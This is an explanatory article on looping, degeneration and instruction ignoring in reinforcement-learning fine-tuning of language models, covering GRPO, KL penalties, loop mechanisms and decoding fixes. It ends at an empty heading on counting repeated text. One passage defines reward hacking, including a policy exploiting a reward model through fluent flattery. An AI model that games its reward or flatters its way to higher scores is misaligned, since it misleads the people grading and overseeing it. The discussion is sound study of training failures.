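# Instruction ignoring and text degeneration in the reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

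## The two failures and the training process in which they appear

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to continue text from an enormous corpus. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades each answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use the method to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve performance in mathematics and programming. Two failures recur in models trained this way. In text degeneration, the output collapses into repetition, gibberish or empty filler. In instruction ignoring, the output is readable and may contain the right answer, but it disregards something the prompt asked for.

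Suppose a user writes, "What is 17 × 24? Answer in French, in at most ten words." A model that degenerates may begin sensibly by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, then repeat "Wait, let me check the second product again" until the software cuts the response off at its maximum length (truncation), before the model has given an answer. A model that ignores instructions may instead write four English sentences of correct working that end in the right answer, 408, but break the instructions on language and length.

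### From prompt to update

The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over possible responses. Given a prompt, the policy generates several responses, called rollouts, by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward function gives each rollout a number, the reward. The algorithm subtracts an average from the reward and scales the difference to get the rollout's advantage. It then updates the policy's parameters so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable in their contexts and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. The updated policy then generates the next round of rollouts.

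Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before reinforcement learning, trains the model to imitate example responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as updating the model on each token, and reinforcement learning from human feedback as tuning whole responses and also showing the model which ones to avoid. This difference matters for both failures because the policy has no example response to imitate during reinforcement learning, so training can reinforce any text that scores well.

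The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), computes advantages with the help of a second network, usually of similar size to the policy, that predicts the eventual reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network and used the average of a group of rollouts in its place. The result is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of G rollouts to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model of that name, gives the advantage of rollout i as

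$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the French arithmetic prompt, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. The first rollout is the correct English paragraph, the second is a short French sentence with the wrong product, the third is the loop, and the fourth is a wrong answer in English. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations sum to 0.75, so dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The first rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size, as here. Dividing by one less than the group size would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among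 the things the estimate depends on.

Every token of the first rollout gets the advantage of 1.73, including the English words that the user did not want. The French sentence gets −0.58, the same as the loop, although it is the only reply in the right language and of the right length. If all four rollouts had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean, so the rewards would have given the update no direction, regardless of the quality of the text.

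### The objective, the KL penalty and entropy

The advantages enter an objective that training maximizes. In DeepSeek's notation, with q for the prompt and o_i for a rollout, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

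Here π_θ is the current policy and π_old is the version that generated the rollouts, so ρ_i measures how much the update has so far changed the probability of that rollout. Clipping limits this change. Once the ratio of a rollout with positive advantage exceeds 1+ε, raising it further does not increase the objective. Many implementations, including *Klear-Reasoner*, compute the ratio for each token and average over the length of the response.

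The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model π_ref, typically a copy of the policy from before this training. DeepSeek estimates the distance as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the rollout divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 when the policy has made a response twice as probable as it was under the reference model, and about 5.9 when it has made it a thousand times as probable. The estimate is multiplied by a coefficient β, which was 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. An estimate of 5.9 then gives a penalty of about 0.006, which is very small beside an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited the speed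 of the drift more than its total extent. Some later work omits the term from its objective, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

The placement of the KL penalty also matters. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, and the deductions add up over a response, which DeepSeek points out may limit its length. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. This suits long reasoning, but it may also remove a restraint on repetitive loops, which make responses long too.

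One more quantity is basic to what follows. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a distribution over four equally likely tokens is 1.39 (in natural logarithms). If one token has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, entropy is 0.17. Training lowers entropy when its updates keep raising the probability of tokens that are already likely. Temperature, a sampling setting, flattens or sharpens the same distribution without training. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 because higher values led to incoherent text.

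### Where the reward comes from

Rewards for open-ended requests usually come from a reward model, a trained network that predicts how people would rate a response. In the classic recipe Lambert describes, developers train a language model to follow user questions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Preferences can also come from a language model. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, each judged four times by another of its own language models, with the order of the two responses randomized.

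In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's outputs, for example by comparing a final number with a reference answer or by compiling code and running it against tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a reward of this type, which gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between designated tags.

Reward models and verifiers fail in different ways. A reward model responds to the whole text, including its tone and language, but its score is an estimate, and during long training a policy can learn to produce text that the model overrates. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks after observing that they were prone to exploitation in large-scale training. When it added preference-based rewards for general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps for the same reason. A verifier is much harder to fool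 on the property it tests, but no other property affects its score. If a prompt asks for an answer in French, a verifier that checks only the arithmetic will still reward a correct answer in another language.

### What counts as each failure

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses "text degeneration" for text that is repetitive, uninformative and dull. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the term has to be somewhat wider and cover output that breaks down into repetition, gibberish or empty filler. The most commonly studied form is looping, in which the same words, statements or actions recur without progress. The condition "without progress" excludes useful repetition, such as a song's refrain or a programmer rerunning the same test after each change to the code. A model can also loop without repeating exact text, by restating one doubt in different words for thousands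 of tokens or, if it operates software, by opening the same file again and again.

Instruction ignoring is output that disregards some or all of what the prompt asked for. It can be counted when the prompt contains constraints, each a single checkable requirement such as a length limit, a language or a format. The French arithmetic prompt has two constraints, and the English paragraph breaks both, whether or not its answer is correct. Instruction ignoring and degeneration overlap in practice, because a response that loops until truncation will also miss most of what the user requested. A count of broken constraints includes such responses unless the evaluator removes them. Language mixing does not fit neatly under either definition. Reasoning that switches from English to Chinese halfway can still be sound, so it is not strictly degeneration, and it breaks an instruction only if the prompt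 set the language.

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. It can cause either failure (careless scoring can reward repetition, for example), and it is easy to mistake for the failure itself. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes the general pattern, in which the true objective improves for a while along with the proxy that training optimizes, then gets worse as the proxy keeps rising. But a failure can also occur without reward hacking. The English paragraph in the example earned its point by being correct, as the designers intended, and the update still made it more likely. A policy can also hack the reward without showing either failure, for instance by exploiting a reward model with flattery that is fluent and follows every constraint in the prompt.

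Loss of variety between responses is different from looping, which is repetition within one response. A policy that has lost variety gives almost the same poem each time someone asks for one, but each poem may contain no degenerate text. A policy that loops in one sample may not loop in the next. Low entropy can accompany both symptoms, which is perhaps why people conflate them.

### Repetition before and after DeepSeek-R1-Zero

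Language models repeated themselves before anyone fine-tuned them with reinforcement learning. The standard early reference is Holtzman and colleagues (2020), who studied degeneration in ordinary decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, is especially prone to degeneration. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. Unlikelihood training changes the model instead of the decoding, by adding a term to the training loss that lowers the probability of unwanted repeats.

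Quark then used reinforcement learning to reduce text degeneration. The method samples text from the model, sorts the samples by reward into equal bins, and puts a special token naming the bin in front of each sample. The model trains on all the bins, with a KL penalty toward the original model, and is given the token for the highest-reward bin when it is used. To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues rewarded text with a high share of distinct n-grams, which here are sequences of two to four consecutive tokens. They trained the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text and tested it with greedy decoding, where repetition is worst.

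| Training | Repeated three-token runs (%) | Perplexity on human text | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood training | 65.18 | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 30.62 | 26.22 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood training | 13.35 | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 12.14 | 27.97 | 3.87 |

Quark alone halved the repetition but did worse than unlikelihood training alone. Lu and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the unlikelihood loss acts directly on repeated tokens, while the reward is a single number for a whole text. Human raters clearly preferred the combination of Quark and unlikelihood training, although it fit human writing slightly less well, which appears in the table as higher perplexity. The experiment establishes these results only for a small model under greedy decoding, with a reward that directly measured repetition.

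In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues rewarded the model for avoiding toxic language. Training only on the bin of highest-reward samples cut toxicity further than training on all the bins, but the ratio of distinct two-token sequences to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and the perplexity of the output under a larger model rose from 12.72 to 21.92. Removing the KL penalty while keeping all the bins did far less damage, raising perplexity only to 13.29. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model trained only on the highest-reward samples overfitted to them.

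DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, made the issue prominent for reasoning models. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the policy could discover. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the limit on rollout length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

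DeepSeek's paper reports "poor readability" and "language mixing" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's writing, with English and Chinese sometimes in a single chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer. The often-cited complaint about repetition comes from the model card, the description that accompanies the downloadable weights, which lists "endless repetition" before the other two problems. The paper contains indirect evidence of repetition, since DeepSeek used repetition detection to discard some of the correct answers it had collected from DeepSeek-R1-Zero as raw material for the model's successor.

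For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, accepting a slight loss of performance. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, the score rose from 46.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to 83.3 percent for the finished model. The card, which Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1 Zero* reproduces, still advises users to run the R1 models at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition or incoherent output.

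The card does not establish that reinforcement learning caused the loops, because DeepSeek gave no rate for them there and no comparison with DeepSeek-V3-Base sampled at the same length and temperature. GPT-2 looped after only likelihood training on text, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have inherited the tendency to loop from its base model and had more chances to loop because its outputs could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

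## Why a model that starts repeating itself keeps repeating

A looping model picks its tokens in the same way as a model that is writing normally. It loops when those tokens lead back to an earlier decision and it makes the same choice again. An explanation has to cover why the model can pick a step backwards over one that makes progress, and why the repeats accumulating in the context don't change that choice. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) investigated both questions in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, first by measuring open reasoning models and then by training small models on an artificial task.

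### Looping rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram occurred in it at least 20 times. Most of the models were distilled, which here means trained by SFT on reasoning traces that a larger "teacher" model wrote. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill models this way on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the OpenThinker3 models were trained on traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team.

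| Model | Parameters (billions) | Looping responses under greedy decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 | 54 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 | 10 |
| QwQ (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 32 | 4 |

Larger models looped less within each family, and every model looped less as the temperature rose. The most informative result is that the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped at a rate of 30 percent, against 4 percent for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop exactly as often, so OpenThinker3 must have learned different probabilities. Pipis and colleagues call such differences errors in learning and regard them as a key cause of looping. The comparison shows that OpenThinker3 made these errors, but not what they were.

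Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13 percent of those to the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that these models often got stuck after finding the answer, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they found the answer more often when the problem was easy.

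### Hard steps lose to easy ones

One greedy response from OpenThinker3-1.5B shows what a learning error can look like. The problem was to find the probability that, when twelve letters are grouped at random into six two-letter words, the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings sensibly, then endlessly repeated that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight into the problem in one of the student's continuations and in 34 of the teacher's. Useful continuations existed at that point, but the student gave them very little probability.

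Proposition 3.1 in the paper derives this imbalance from ordinary likelihood training. Suppose there are n kinds of context, all equally common. In contexts of kind i, the training data continue with a "hard" action a_i, such as the correct next step of a proof, with probability 1 − p. With probability p they continue with an "easy" action a₀, such as restating a known fact, which is the same in every context. Now suppose the learner cannot tell the kinds of context apart. It has to use a single set of probabilities q₀, q₁, …, q_n everywhere, and its average loss is

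$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

At the minimum, moving a small amount of probability from one action to another cannot lower the loss. The ratio of an action's weight in the formula to its probability must therefore be the same for all actions, so p/q₀ = ((1 − p)/n)/q_i. Because the weights and the probabilities each sum to one, this ratio is one, which gives q₀ = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n. The learner thus reproduces how often each action occurs across all contexts combined. The easy action keeps its full share, p, because it is available in every context, while the hard actions split the remaining 1 − p.

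With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step has probability 0.7 and the easy action 0.3 in every context of the training data. The learner cannot tell the five candidate steps apart, so it gives each of them 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the easy action 0.3. Greedy decoding would always move forward on the true probabilities, but it always picks the easy action on the learned ones. Three indistinguishable candidates are enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23. If the easy action returns the model to where it was, greedy decoding picks it again.

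The proposition describes an extreme case in which the learner cannot distinguish the contexts at all. Pipis and colleagues tested whether a real Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, behaves similarly, using a task with known probabilities. The task uses a star graph, which has several separate paths leading from a root to different leaves. The prompt lists the graph's edges under shuffled labels and names a start node, which leads only to the root, and a goal leaf. The model trains on walks that step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. These walks crudely imitate a chain of thought that makes progress but occasionally starts over. Every step is easy to learn except the one at the root, where the model must choose among five edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had already found that Transformers trained on next-token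 prediction fail to learn this choice, although they can represent it.

A learner that considers only its current node would alternate between start and root forever under greedy decoding. A Transformer reads the whole walk so far, so it might escape. Pipis and colleagues trained one with about 85 million parameters, then retrained it because a padding error had affected the first version of their synthetic experiments. Many of the retrained model's greedy walks alternated between start and root until the token budget ran out, and only 5.48 percent reached the goal, compared with 20 percent for picking a path at random. On a graph with shorter paths, where the model learned which edge to take at the root, greedy looping disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

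Loops returned even on the shorter graph when the model was smaller. In a version with more node labels, a 12-layer model never went from the root back to the start under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Limited capacity is therefore a plausible reason why small reasoning models loop more. Averaged over their visits to the root, the 2-layer and 1-layer models gave the reset probabilities of 0.47 and 0.75, well above the 0.3 in the training data, which the proposition does not predict. These models had overlearned the easy action as well as spreading the hard action's probability across many choices.

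The mechanism depends on easy backward steps in the training data, and reasoning traces contain many of them, such as restating, rechecking and starting over. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is why the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models hardly looped on the same problems.

### Errors that persist over time

In some loops, the model moves forward on every pass but then returns to an earlier step. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in odd positions must sum to 18, then made a mistake that implied the last digit was zero. Several times, it flagged the contradiction, went back and made the same mistake again.

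Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a star graph without any hard choice. Each training walk now took one of five edges at the root, chosen uniformly at random, followed it to the leaf, and returned to the start if the leaf was wrong. A perfect learner would give each edge a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities deviated slightly from this, and the deviations persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the slightly favoured edge. The most visited branch received 11.84 visits per walk on average, and only 44.43 percent of the walks reached the goal.

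The model's copying of its own earlier choice cannot explain all of the persistence; the deviations are part of what the model has learned about that graph. The researchers checked this by looking at the second-ranked edge, which greedy decoding never takes. It stayed the same across 60 percent of consecutive visits to the root, compared with 80 percent for the top-ranked edge. If the deviations were independent from visit to visit, both figures would be around 20 percent.

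After training on walks in which each branch already tried had its probability lowered by 0.1, the model never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

The two mechanisms can also combine. In a graph with ten branches, the training walks chose the correct branch with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Suppose the model cannot tell the ten apart at first. After it goes down one of those four wrong branches and comes back, it can recognize that branch because it now appears in the walk, but the other nine still look alike. The model then gives the recognized branch its true probability of 0.125 and splits the remaining 0.875 among the other nine, about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding returns to the branch that already failed. Pipis and colleagues propose this as a possible explanation for why they measured an average of 16.89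 visits to the most visited branch and an accuracy of 15 percent.

### Rising confidence once a loop has begun

The model becomes more certain as it repeats, though neither mechanism requires this. In both AIME responses described above, the probability of the top-ranked token looked normal at the start of the final loop and then climbed toward 1.

A small amount of repetitive training text can produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand of the star-graph training walks with a walk that goes back and forth endlessly between start and root. This hardly changed the model's predictions early in a walk, but the probability of another reset rose with each return to the root, approaching 1 for most walks. Without these examples, the probability stayed near 0.3 or drifted down. At temperature 0.2, the average number of resets at the root rose from 6.16 to 33.52.

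So few examples are enough because ordinary training walks rarely repeat the same round many times. An ordinary walk goes from start to root and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The probability of five such rounds in a row is 0.21⁵, or about 0.0004, which is less than the 0.001 share of endless loops. After five rounds, the walk is therefore more likely to be an endless loop than an ordinary walk, and a learner that has fitted the data well should predict another round. Web text also contains some long repetitive sequences, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that a language model may learn the same inference from them.

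The digit problem gives some evidence that repetitive earlier text can make a model loop even if it rarely loops on its own. When QwQ-32B continued the student's response from the first contradiction, all five of its greedy continuations corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. When it continued from a later point, inside the student's final loop, all five got stuck in that loop. The later passage may also have been harder to continue for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

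### Statement loops and numerical loops

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied what happens inside the network when a model loops, using tasks chosen to provoke loops. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 prompts in seven equal groups. Three groups ask for long arithmetic, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places, and four ask for recursive reasoning, such as the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about circles of liars and truth-tellers. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which a string of digits recurs, from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur.

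Statement loops are more common in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, base and instruction-tuned models produced numerical loops on 14 to 25 percent of prompts and statement loops on fewer than 3 percent. Open reasoning models produced numerical loops at broadly similar rates, but their rates of statement loops ranged from 4 percent for Qwen3-32B to 45 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This is consistent with the explanation that models learn the backward steps that lead to statement loops from reasoning traces.

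The numerical rates need some caution because a correct answer can meet the benchmark's definition of a numerical loop. One sample prompt asks for 700 decimals of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues accept that repeated digits are often a legitimate part of a calculation, so they leave numerical loops out of their prediction method.

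The researchers also describe different triggers for digit loops and statement loops. In arithmetic, a run of recurring digits fills the recent context and the model continues the pattern. Statement loops tend to start when the model has not found a solution but keeps going. It writes more and more sentences opening with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe", each beginning another attempt. The researchers grouped the sentences of a response into 200 clusters by their hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes internally for each token. The sequence of clusters began to repeat well before the wording did, so the model was already returning to the same few ideas while its sentences still differed.

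Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the operation by which a Transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the two models they studied most closely, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, attention concentrated on the first few tokens of the text and on the most recent ones. This is harmless in normal text, but once the last hundred or so tokens consist of repeats, most of the attention falls on repeats, which makes another repeat more likely. When repetition set in, entropy dropped to almost zero, and the hidden states of corresponding tokens became nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Just before repetition began, attention to words like "Wait" was also unusually high. They treat this as a cause of the loop, but it could equally be a symptom of the model being stuck, because they only compared 50 looping responses with 50 others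 and did not alter the attention to see whether loops would stop.

The two studies disagree about model size. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either scale or distillation, probably in part because they pooled unrelated model families. Among the R1-Distill-Qwen models, their total loop rates fall from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 56 at 14 billion and 50 at 32 billion, the same direction that Pipis and colleagues report. The Qwen3 models show no such trend, with rates between 27 and 31 percent at all three sizes. Distillation does not always make a model prone to loops, since a later distilled model, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped on only 15 percent of the prompts, half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The studies also differ because Duan and colleagues used arithmetic tasks and applied a mild repetition penalty in all runs of the open models.

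Because the hidden states begin to cycle early, Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops before they start. A linear classifier gives each sentence i a score x_i, which is higher when the hidden states resemble those of a loop. A running total then accumulates whatever exceeds the normal level r:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The total falls back toward zero in normal text and grows when high scores persist. An alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, the method caught 64 to 76 percent of loops before the repetition began, by an average of 37 to 51 sentences. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of responses that never looped. Duan and colleagues describe this rate as low, but it would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one response in twenty loops, a detector that catches 76 percent of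 loops and raises false alarms on 28 percent of the other responses is right in only about one alarm out of eight.

An alarm can trigger the insertion of a sentence telling the model to conclude and answer. With an early alarm, 88 percent of the looping responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, compared with 80 percent when the sentence was inserted only after visible repetition. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were correct.

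### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from distilled models or synthetic tasks, and none of the experiments isolates how reinforcement learning creates or removes loops. The R1-Distill, OpenThinker3 and star-graph models all learned by imitating text. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning and rarely looped, but it differs from the models distilled from it in size and many other ways. Pipis and colleagues compared only one model with and without reinforcement learning, and that Phi-4 model looped at nearly the same rate after a light round of it.

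Pipis and colleagues argue that the hard-step mechanism should also apply to reinforcement learning. Sampling several rollouts and reinforcing the correct ones is roughly like training a model on a better version of itself, the best of k attempts, so a gap remains between the source of the data and the learner. The analogy is reasonable but leaves out half of the update, because Proposition 3.1 describes a learner that only imitates. An algorithm such as GRPO also lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage, and a rollout that loops until truncation will normally have a negative advantage if any other rollout in its group succeeds. Whether this is enough to outweigh the mechanism has to be tested empirically.

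### Temperature

Raising the temperature is the standard remedy, though it helps only up to a point. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the worked example, where the reset has probability 0.3 and each of five edges has 0.14, the model resets every time at temperature 0. It resets on 90 percent of its visits to the root at temperature 0.2, 48 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 1, so it soon leaves the root and the loop ends.

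But the five edges remain equally likely at every temperature, so the correct edge is no more likely than any of the four wrong ones. Even at infinite temperature, where all six options would be equally likely, the model would choose the correct edge one time in six, compared with seven times in ten in the training data. In the experiment, accuracy rose from below chance under greedy decoding to about chance at higher temperatures, but no further.

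Accuracy improved much more when the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, because the model then learned to try a different branch after a failure. At temperature 1, however, the model still needed 67.4 tokens on average, 2.7 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would need. It reached the goal within the budget in 72 percent of cases, while the process that generated the training walks nearly always did. Raising the temperature worked far better in the task with uniform choices at the root, where the learned probabilities were almost right. Accuracy rose to about 99 percent, and the walks averaged 29.6 tokens, against 29.9 for the training process. Raising the temperature thus works well when the errors in the learned probabilities are small, but is only a stopgap when they are large. This is consistent with results from real models, since the OpenThinker3 students still wrote considerably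 longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, where looping had mostly disappeared.

Duan and colleagues used LoopBench to measure how much randomness in sampling affects repetition. Their three settings varied both the temperature and the number of candidate tokens the sampler could choose from, so the differences in results are not due to temperature alone.

| Model | Statement loops (%) at T = 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Numerical loops (%) at T = 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
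|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 / 44.9 / 3.9 | 30.6 / 17.1 / 14.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.9 / 5.8 / 2.1 | 38.1 / 24.3 / 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.4 / 0.8 / 2.6 | 51.4 / 19.0 / 14.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4 / 13.4 / 9.0 | 19.7 / 27.8 / 38.9 |

Statement loops almost disappear in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 1. At 0.6, which is within the range DeepSeek recommends for its R1 models, they still occur on nearly half of these adversarial prompts. As the temperature rises, numerical loops decline and then level off in most models, but in Phi-4-reasoning they become twice as common.

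### Penalties on repeated tokens

Decoding software can also penalize tokens that have already occurred by lowering their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The usual repetition penalty applies the same fixed rule however often a token has occurred, while the frequency penalty grows with each occurrence. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) explains why both work badly for long reasoning. A mild repetition penalty does not stop loops, and a strong one makes it hard for the model to write spaces and full stops. Over thousands of tokens, the frequency penalty grows until it suppresses the most common words. The model then repeats some other token until the penalty on that one becomes too high, and moves on to the next.

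Their alternative penalizes repeated sequences and forgets old ones. It borrows from the Lempel-Ziv method of file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. A token that would make the text easier to compress gets a lower score. For each candidate token, the LZ penalty adds α times the following amount to the logit:

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \log|\mathcal{A}| & \text{if the token is absent from the recent window} \\ \log \delta & \text{if it occurred } \delta \text{ tokens back but continues no repeat} \\ \log\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if it extends a repeat of length } l \text{ from } d \text{ tokens back} \end{cases}$$

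Here |𝒜| is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, a window of 512 and binary logarithms, the amount ranges from about −1 for a token that extends a long repeat to +17 for one that is new to the window. Ginart and colleagues set α to 0.15, so the largest possible difference between two tokens is 2.7 logits, which changes their relative odds by a factor of about 15. With that difference, greedy decoding would choose a new token with a probability of 0.07 over a repeating token with a probability of 0.9. If the repeating token had a probability of 0.999, it would be chosen over any alternative. Because the model's confidence rises during a loop, the penalty presumably works by breaking repeats while they are still short.

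The researchers tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at temperatures from 0 to 1, using AIME and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The penalty reduced degenerate repetition to effectively zero, even under greedy decoding, without hurting benchmark scores. The ordinary repetition penalty, at its best setting, still left repetition rates of up to about 4 percent at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty failed badly even at low strengths. The LZ penalty reduced throughput by 0.55 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.03 percent for one with 32 billion.

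Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may interfere with requests for deliberate repetition, such as writing one letter a hundred times. It also misses loops in which the model rephrases the same idea, because it responds only to matching tokens. Like temperature, it doesn't change the learned probabilities, so a model forced out of a repeated sentence still has to find the hard step. Unchanged benchmark scores suggest that the penalty did no harm on these questions, but a weaker model might keep writing without finding that step. Penalties in the training reward, however, can change the learned probabilities.

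### Cutting the repeats out of the attention cache

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes which earlier text attention can reach. During generation, a Transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token in each attention layer, so that it does not have to recompute them. This store is called the KV cache. To choose the next token, the model compares a query vector from the current position with the stored keys and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

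Xu and colleagues show how the cache can keep a loop going. Many models encode position so that the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on where they are in the text. If the text repeats every P tokens, the current query is almost the same as the one P tokens ago, and it matches almost the same keys at the same distances. The attention weights and the next token therefore come out the same, and each repetition adds another near-identical copy to the cache. Systems that save memory by discarding the entries with the least attention can make the loop worse, because the repeated tokens receive the most attention and the other entries are discarded first.

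LoopGuard monitors the output for falling diversity, high compressibility and sustained near-certainty. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the beginning of the prompt, a sparse sample of the older text and a cleaned selection of recent tokens, and generation resumes from what was kept. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text next time.

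In tests with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens, it reduced the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points. This also strengthens the attention account of why loops persist, because removing the supposed cause mostly stopped the loops. However, the size of the reduction depends on the prompts, which Xu and colleagues designed to induce loops. (Their benchmark is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues.) Half of the prompts require the model to extract strictly formatted data from long, noisy news text. The other half require it to draft, correct itself, expand and repeat, so some of the repetition there is close to the requested output.

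## How repetition is detected

The measured rate of looping depends on the rule used to define a loop. The simplest rules count repeated text, while more complex ones use the model's hidden states or a second language model's classification. All of them misclassify some text, and the simple ones flag a lot of good writing.

### Counting repeated text

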